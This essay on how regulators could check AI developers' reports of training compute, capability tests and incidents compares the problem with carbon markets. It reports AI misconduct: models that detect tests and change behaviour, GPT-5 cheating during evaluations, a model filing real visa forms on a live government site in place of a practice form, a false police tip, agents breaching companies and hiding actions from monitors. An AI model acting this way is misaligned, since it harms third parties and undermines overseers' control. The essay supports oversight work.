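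Chip sales put a similar upper limit on the compute a company can use. At 35% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 37,000 H100 chips for three months or 9,000 for a year, and fewer with newer chips. A seller's records can therefore rule out most companies. They are less useful for checking the few dozen that own or rent chips on this scale, which are the companies whose compute is in doubt.

The same 37,000 chips would draw roughly 50 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which grid operators would notice. But a company can train one model at several sites, or train models and serve users at the same site, so regulators can't isolate a training run from electricity meter readings.

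Independent researchers combine such clues. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Even if that figure is wrong by a factor of three, the model is above 10²⁶. An estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ with the same uncertainty would run from 7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶, and wouldn't settle whether the law applied. These estimates depend on what companies choose to disclose. Epoch could account for the reinforcement learning used to train Grok 4 because xAI had shown a chart comparing its compute with that of pre-training.

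Companies have mostly told outsiders less over time. OpenAI gave no compute figure in its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and the developers of other leading closed models have generally done the same. Meta and DeepSeek published their chip-hours and token counts, but for models they released openly. Outsiders can therefore check the count more easily for open models than for the closed models that lead the field. Any figures that developers send to the Commission are confidential.

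### Permits for compute

A threshold gives a company a reason to undercount compute only if its model is close to the threshold. A market in compute permits would give every developer a reason to undercount every operation. Christoph proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for them and auction tradable permits. An independent evaluation would set a multiplier for each developer, so that developers with strong safeguards need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

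Auctioning permits requires no baseline, so developers would have no reason to inflate their past compute, but they would still gain by understating their current compute. Suppose a permit for 10²⁴ operations costs $50,000. A developer that uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need 500 permits, which cost $25 million. If the regulator adopted the Commission's 30% margin, the developer could report as little as 3.85 × 10²⁶ and save almost $6 million. Christoph's comparison with smokestacks also makes compute seem easier to measure than it is. The CO2 from a tonne of fuel is far more predictable than the operations a chip does in an hour, which can vary by a factor of two or three.

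Christoph concedes that the regulator would have to stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller ones, and that carbon markets suffered from over-allocation. To set the cap, the regulator would also rely on developers to report how much compute they use and how much they would use without a cap, as European governments relied on companies' own figures in 2004.

Bornstein and Bedi want to cap inference, the compute a company uses to answer its customers, instead of training. They aim to save energy and help smaller companies, and they worry that limits on training would hold back research. Companies would get free allowances for the electricity their computing operations use. Bornstein and Bedi prefer to set these allowances by a benchmark rather than by past use. A company's allowances would equal the number of operations it performs × the electricity an operation should take (the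 benchmark) × an adjustment factor.

The paper offers a proof that the permit scheme reduces compute. In its model, a company's compute use depends on the cost of an operation, a, and the price of a permit for it, b. In one of the simplest cases, the company performs 1/√a units of compute without the scheme and 1/√(a + b) with it. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, use falls from 10 units to 5. But the model treats the permit price as fixed, and the number of permits the company receives has no effect on how much it computes. If governments hand out too many permits, b falls to zero, as the price of European carbon allowances did in 2007, and use returns to 10 units.

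Operations are also a weak measure of output. Sales records can confirm how much cement a plant made, but nobody buys operations, and the paper doesn't say who would verify the count. If the benchmark were 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 10¹⁸ operations and an efficient company needed only 0.3, each 10¹⁸ pointless operations would earn it 0.1 spare allowances. Running them would be profitable if an allowance sold for more than three times the price of a kilowatt-hour. The refrigerant plants that made waste gas in order to destroy it had the same kind of incentive.

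### Who would supply the baseline

Permits based on past use would need a baseline, and the different ways of counting would matter again. Suppose a regulator gives three developers free training permits for 90% of the compute they used last year, a normal year, but doesn't say how to count it. As in the earlier table, their total compute, including synthetic data and abandoned runs, was 24% more than the compute for the items the state laws list. The developers count everything for the baseline, then count only the listed items when they have to surrender permits a year later.

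| Developer (10²⁴ operations) | Listed items only | Everything | Permits (90% of everything) | Permits needed with no cut | Spare permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 372 | 335 | 300 | 35 |
| B | 200 | 248 | 223 | 200 | 23 |
| C | 100 | 124 | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| Total | 600 | 744 | 670 | 600 | 70 |

The regulator wanted a 10% cut. If the developers had used the same counting method in both years, they would have been 60 permits short. Instead they have 70 to spare, even though none of them has reported a false number. Requiring one counting rule for both years would prevent this, but it would not stop developers from exaggerating their utilisation in the baseline year.

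Outsiders can't give the regulator a precise baseline. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer its users, assuming that its model has 500 billion parameters and that a prompt and its answer average 750 tokens. If the average were 7,500 tokens, the estimate would be ten times higher. The regulator could get chip-hours from cloud bills for some developers, but not for those with their own data centres.

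The notifications that developers have sent to the European Commission since August 2025 may be the best source on training compute. A high figure could only bring developers more duties, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The fuel data used to set baselines in the American sulphur market had the same advantage. But the notifications cover only models above 10²⁵ operations, are allowed a 30% error, and often contain a forecast made before training began.

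Any baseline would also go out of date quickly. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the energy used to train leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. If compute grew at that rate, permits for 90% of last year's use would cover only 38% of this year's. A regulator that did not want to cut use that sharply would have to forecast growth. If it expected a 2.4-fold increase and use only doubled, it would issue 20% too many permits, even if every developer reported accurately.

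## Capability: AI developers testing and grading their own models

Reporting a model's capabilities takes more judgment than reporting its training compute, which is awkward to count but is at least a number of operations. The developer must first decide which abilities matter, how to test them, how much effort to put into the tests and what result would be alarming.

The law leaves most of these decisions to the company. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework that states its risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them, but each company picks its own thresholds. With each major model, developers also publish a system card, a long document describing their tests and conclusions. Anthropic discloses a lot voluntarily, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so its decisions are among the easiest to follow.

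### Two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, but in 2026 it judged that four successive models fell short of CB-2.

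A company can also reword its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to CB-2 and to the threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the new CB-2 wording is narrower, because it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find another way around it. (He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.)

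In the European carbon market, the national authority has to approve a plant's monitoring plan before the plant can use it. In California, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one model in two versions on 9 November 2026, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

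Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, which concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. The results pointed in different directions:

| Result | Suggests |
|---|---|
| Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | The model gives a lot of help, and more than before |
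| 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without it | The model gives a lot of help |
| No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The model can't replace an expert |
| The model relied on loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes | The model can't replace an expert |

Anthropic gave more weight to the last two rows. If its framework had defined CB-2 as saving a team ten working days, Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the threshold, since sixteen hours is two working days and the model therefore saved about 13. If the framework had defined it as a feasibility score of 5, the model would have fallen well short. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but asks what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

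The judgement had been close for months. In June, Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and in September it held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

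Comparing each model with the last one makes it easy to miss a gradual change. Five successive improvements of 20% compound to almost 150%, although none looks dramatic. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies add intermediate levels and commit in advance to which results would trigger them. That would leave less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in.

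A mistaken verdict would probably have had limited consequences for the public versions so far, because Anthropic applied extra biological safeguards to them anyway. But the verdicts depend on very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, and only three judged the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. They were more worried that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its biological and chemical tests, although it had asked outsiders to check for other risks.

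### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, including the instructions they write, the tools they provide and the number of attempts they allow. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences. The model had a graphics chip, two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer $50. The human experts had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimated that such work is paid at $150 to $250 an hour. They also estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources as the model, and asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how its score changed with more tokens.

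The rules for counting a success matter as much as the budget. Suppose a model answers each question in a test correctly on 97% of tries. It scores about 97% if the developer counts a single try, but about 86% if each point requires five correct answers in a row. The second rule raises the same model's error rate from 3% to 14%.

A developer that wants to know whether a model is reliable should use the strict rule. The opposite rule makes more sense for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once. The table shows how much the results under the two rules can differ if the attempts are independent.

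| Success rate on one attempt | Succeeds five times out of five | Succeeds at least once in ten | Succeeds at least once in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% | 92% |

A company could truthfully report that its model fails a dangerous task 95% of the time, when anyone with the patience for fifty attempts would probably succeed. (This assumes that the attacker can tell a success from a failure, which is much easier with a hacked computer than with a biological weapon.)

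Testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure its refusals rather than its abilities. For this reason, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 in a test on planning a covert influence campaign.

Coal has the same carbon content in the laboratory as in the furnace, but some AI models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even a careful and honest developer can get the wrong figure. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this makes disclosure a weak remedy, since a regulator that gets every document and the model itself still may not know how the model behaves outside a test.

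Testers have begun to check whether models underperform on purpose. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, had an AI system review the reasoning that GPT-5 produced during tests in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. Part of METR's confidence in its conclusion came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so METR still relied partly on the company's word.

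### Publishing the best score

Developers want high scores when they advertise their models, and they can get them without making any up. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It had run only 477 of them, because the other 23 didn't work on its systems, and it said so in a note. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had just scored 74.5% on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been between 71.5% and 76.1%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved, so the omission could have decided which company was ahead.

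A company can also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. A reader who saw only that score would overrate the model, even though the score was genuine.

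The notes to a results table sometimes reveal that a comparison between companies is almost meaningless. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the notes state that the table shows each model at its highest effort setting, that Anthropic ran one of the tests itself, and that each company's score on one cybersecurity benchmark comes from different tasks. A difference between two companies' scores on that benchmark may therefore reflect the tasks instead of the models.

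Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders would find selective reporting even harder to detect when a company benefits from a low score rather than a high one, since it can stop testing early.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's framework also covers the danger that AI will take over AI research and make progress too fast to control. By February 2026 its models had reached the top of the scale on many of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show how close a model was to replacing researchers. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

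METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. The sample of 16 was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If one in ten employees thought the model could replace a researcher, there would still be a 19% chance that none of 16 employees chosen at random would say so.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release. Its own tests had found that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's report.

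By August Anthropic had a better test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that the company would expect a model that could fully replace its researchers to score about 85%. Anthropic's best model, known as Model 2, scored 62.8%.

CoBench leaves out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably solve. This makes differences between strong models easier to see but lowers their scores. If Anthropic had started with 1,000 problems and removed 400, and Model 2 could solve all 400, it would score 78% on the original set, compared with 63% on CoBench. Both scores would be accurate, but a reader can't tell how close the model is to replacing researchers without knowing how the company filtered the problems and why it chose 85%.

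### Whether research has doubled in speed

The other part of the threshold for AI research concerns speed. If AI automation doubles the pace of Anthropic's progress, the company treats that as an early warning. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

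METR saw the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public summary was accurate but left out how close the judgement was.

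METR then made its own estimate after its staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors.

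METR's main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, so someone also has to decide what share of the increase in pace is due to AI. METR tentatively guessed 80%. The next table multiplies the increase in pace by AI's share.

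| Measured pace | AI causes 60% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 times | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 times | 2.08 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

By METR's central figures, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold, but the top of the margin of error is clearly above it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed in November.

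As in a carbon market, the result also depends on a baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If the index rose by 10 points a year then and rises by 19 now, the pace is 1.9 times as fast. If a fairer figure for the earlier period would be 13 points, the pace is only 1.5 times as fast. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

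### How much of the research AI does

Companies also publish simpler figures on the work AI does for them. In June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Such figures soon reach policy debates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* cites Anthropic's report as evidence that AI is approaching the point where it can improve itself, and argues that the company understates the danger.

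The share of code that an AI model writes is a poor measure of the share of work it does. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude writes another 400, Claude's share of the code is 80%, even if nobody needs the extra lines.

A company could instead estimate how much of its research AI leads. Suppose its own models rate every project, and they classify 2% of the work as AI-led in February and 30% in August. The models are in effect grading themselves, but the February figure provides a partial check. If they mistook human-led work for AI-led work at a constant rate, that error could account for at most about two of the 30 percentage points, because the February total was only 2%.

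An error that grew between February and August could explain more. Staff may have started to record their work differently, or the raters may count a project as led by AI because AI wrote the log. To find out, someone would have to rate a sample of the same projects independently, but only the company has the records.

A company could also report how often its agents complete research tasks without help, but that average would depend on which tasks staff assign. Suppose the agents succeed at 80% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and 20% of tasks that involve writing code. If staff assign equal numbers of each, the average is 50%.

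If staff then notice what the agents are good at and give them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to 68% even though the agents haven't improved. The average could also fall while the agents improve, if staff start to trust them with harder work. The company could avoid both problems by running the agents on the same set of tasks every few months, although the tasks would gradually become outdated.

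Staff impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may also speed up by less than that, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

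### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders know of Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in its August report. It is the strongest model in that report, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and for generating data.

The in-house model's lead depends on the test. On CoBench it scored 62.8%, while Mythos 5, the strongest model then on sale, scored 50.3%. On Anthropic's index of general benchmarks it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A company that wanted its in-house model to look unremarkable could publish the index score and leave out the CoBench score.

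Developers have to disclose little about models they use in-house. California requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. For in-house use, the state gets only confidential risk summaries, normally every quarter. The EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how a model has been used, including in developing other models.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither set of rules specifies what information to give. A developer could therefore write an accurate summary that leaves out how the model scored, how many staff use it, how long it works without supervision and whether anyone checks its changes to the next model's training. They propose that companies report, among other things:

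- scores on a few public benchmarks that bear on AI research
- the share of the company's internal AI use that goes to in-house models
- whether the models typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

Developers would report benchmark scores with every major internal update, or at least every 90 days. The authors accept that some of this would reveal business secrets, and that news of a big shift towards internal use could push competitors to do the same. They suggest developers publish rough summaries and give regulators the details in confidence. Benchmarks can also become useless once the best models solve nearly everything in them, as Anthropic found in February.

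METR's assessment dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It would also help regulators to have this date for every model, because they could then see how far a company's internal models were ahead of the ones it sells, even without test scores.

### Can anyone measure capability as they measure CO2?

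An inspector who knows how much carbon went into a furnace can calculate how much CO2 came out, and two competent inspectors will get nearly the same answer. Capability has no such fixed conversion, because a model's score also depends on the tasks, tools, instructions and budget used in the test.

Tests also can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time. Someone may also find a better method months later, which would raise the model's measured ability without any change to the model. Verifiers who weigh coal deliveries don't have this problem, because the weight of a delivery doesn't depend on how skilled the verifier is at drawing out a result.

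Carbon accounting also relies on conventions. For example, the number of credits that refrigerant plants earned for destroying a tonne of HFC-23 came from an agreed conversion, which depended on the period over which scientists compared the gas with CO2. Regulators could similarly fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the budget, which would make scores from different companies comparable and stop developers from choosing a flattering protocol. But a fixed protocol measures how a model performs under those rules, while the regulator wants to know what the model could do for a determined attacker.

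The stronger reply is that repeated testing by independent teams can reduce the uncertainty even if no single test settles the question. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a competent team would find the ability 30% of the time if the model had it. The middle column of the table shows how the regulator's 20% estimate should fall as more teams find nothing.

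| Teams that find nothing | Chance of the ability, if teams are independent | Chance of the ability, if teams may share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 8% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 6% |

The last column assumes a one in four chance that, if the ability exists, something hides it from every team. They might all use the same benchmark, or the model might recognise each of their tests. Under this assumption, the estimate never falls below about 6%, however many teams fail to find the ability. Ten teams that test in the same way therefore provide much weaker evidence than a few that use different tasks, work with a version of the model without safeguards, and examine its reasoning as well as its answers.

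## Incidents: AI developers deciding what to report and when

Testers who doubt a capability result can run the test again, but an incident happens once, and usually only the developer has the logs. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form instead, in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications.

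The government learned of this from Anthropic, which had noticed the event, decided it was worth reporting, and chosen when to report it and what to say. A regulator hears of an event only if it gets through all four of these steps or if someone outside the company finds it. So far outsiders have mattered a great deal. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and developers' voluntary disclosures. Several jurisdictions already required reporting at the time.

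### Noticing

In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which it disclosed in July, prompted others to look for similar incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers quickly identified some at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella). Developers found these cases so quickly that the evidence was probably already in the logs.

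Searching logs takes a lot of staff time, though. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and five of them stray into a real system. An automatic monitor that catches 80% of such cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 1,004 alarms a day, of which four are real. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. If the company makes the monitor less sensitive to save staff time, it will notice fewer incidents, even though nobody has decided to hide any.

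Developers also can't see what people do with models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs of it.

### Deciding whether an event counts

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) tells developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

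- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

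A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, repeats this definition almost word for word and excludes a fall in a company's share price from property damage. Illinois uses essentially the same definition.

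Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no reported damage came near $1 billion. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California officials said the event fell below the reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model acting autonomously in ways nobody had requested if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

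The EU's code of practice covers more incidents, counting deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cybersecurity breaches such as cyberattacks or the theft of a model's weights, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. But the code is voluntary, and the AI Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. The European Commission's guidance includes such breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether the company had to, while Herbosch concluded that it did.

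The broadest American definition of an incident dates from October 2026. After Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must report incidents involving their models immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices. These define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. Events where an attacker tricked the agent don't count. No federal law clearly requires companies to report any of these incidents.

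The table applies the definitions to five events, of which only the first two are real. Except for California's decision on the first event, the answers are interpretations of the texts.

| Event | California and New York | EU code | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and break into another company, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes |
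| A model files forms on a live government site instead of a practice one | No | Probably not | Probably |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No, because the model is the victim |
| A model hides its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary work | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | Yes, if significant |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, but a firewall stops it | No | No | No, but it is a near miss |

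A developer makes these judgements itself, with legal advice and before any official has seen the facts. If it decides that an event doesn't qualify, it normally has no duty to record that decision where a regulator could review it.

### Choosing when to tell

The deadlines differ in length and in what sets them running:

| Rules | Deadline runs from | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the incident | 15 days |
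| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The company's determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU code | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois, whose law also takes effect at the start of 2027, has a 72-hour deadline. The EU code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk.

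Suppose engineers see something odd in the logs on day 1, confirm on day 4 that an agent broke into another organisation, and finish their investigation on day 30. If the incident had to be reported in New York, the EU and California, the New York report would be due on day 7 and the European one on day 9. The California report would be due on day 19 if "discovering" means the confirmation. A company could argue for day 45 by claiming that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, an argument that New York's wording rules out for its own deadline.

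OpenAI behaved much like the company in the example after one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The breach happened in June and the government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

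Stricter deadlines in the state laws might not have helped the Australians or the Philadelphia police. Apart from the 24-hour warning, those laws require a developer to tell the state's office, not the organisation its model has harmed. State breach-notification laws require companies to tell the people affected, but only when certain kinds of personal data are exposed, and most of the reported hacks by AI agents exposed none.

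### Choosing what to say

A Californian report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. The company may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. A report under the EU code should include much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause and any relevant data on near misses.

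Even a long report can omit important information. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR, the evaluation nonprofit, investigate. OpenAI staff also told a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). GovAI says such voluntary investigations yielded concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

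An omission can matter a lot even when the rules leave little doubt about what to report, as a road safety case shows. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash on time, but its first reports left out the dragging. Its staff also played a video of the crash to some officials without pointing out the dragging.

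California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the fines, and GM, its owner, ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Reports under the crash rule are easier to check than reports under AI rules. A crash is a physical event at a particular time and place, and this one had a victim, an ambulance crew and a video, so officials soon learned what the report had omitted. When an agent breaks into a computer system, the victim may see the intrusion, but only the developer can see what instructions the agent had, what it tried first and whether anyone was monitoring it.

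### What a count of reports measures

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). This number doesn't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more than its competitors' do, as the figures for three hypothetical developers illustrate:

| Developer | Incidents | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
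|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60% | 50% | 60 |
| B | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| C | 500 | 10% | 20% | 10 |

Developer C has the most incidents but reports the fewest, so a regulator that judged companies by the number they report would reward it. If developer A then halves its incidents from 200 to 100, but now notices 90% of them and reports 80% of those it notices, its reported incidents rise from 60 to 72, and newspapers may well describe this as a deterioration.

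The crash reports have the same weakness. In the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA warned against comparing manufacturers by these counts, partly because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, while other companies often learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint.

Incidents found by outsiders can be used to roughly estimate the share that a company reports. Suppose independent researchers find ten incidents at a developer that has published 19, and four of the ten were already among the 19. That suggests the developer publishes about 40% of its incidents and has had about 48 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely both to be found by outsiders and to be published.

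California will publish its first summary of reported incidents, anonymised and aggregated, on or after 1 January 2027, according to the section of the law reproduced by CounselStack. If the definition is as narrow as the Hugging Face decision suggests, the summary may contain few incidents or none. In that case, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe, the companies didn't notice incidents, or the incidents didn't qualify for reporting.

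### Four of 307 incidents in company filings

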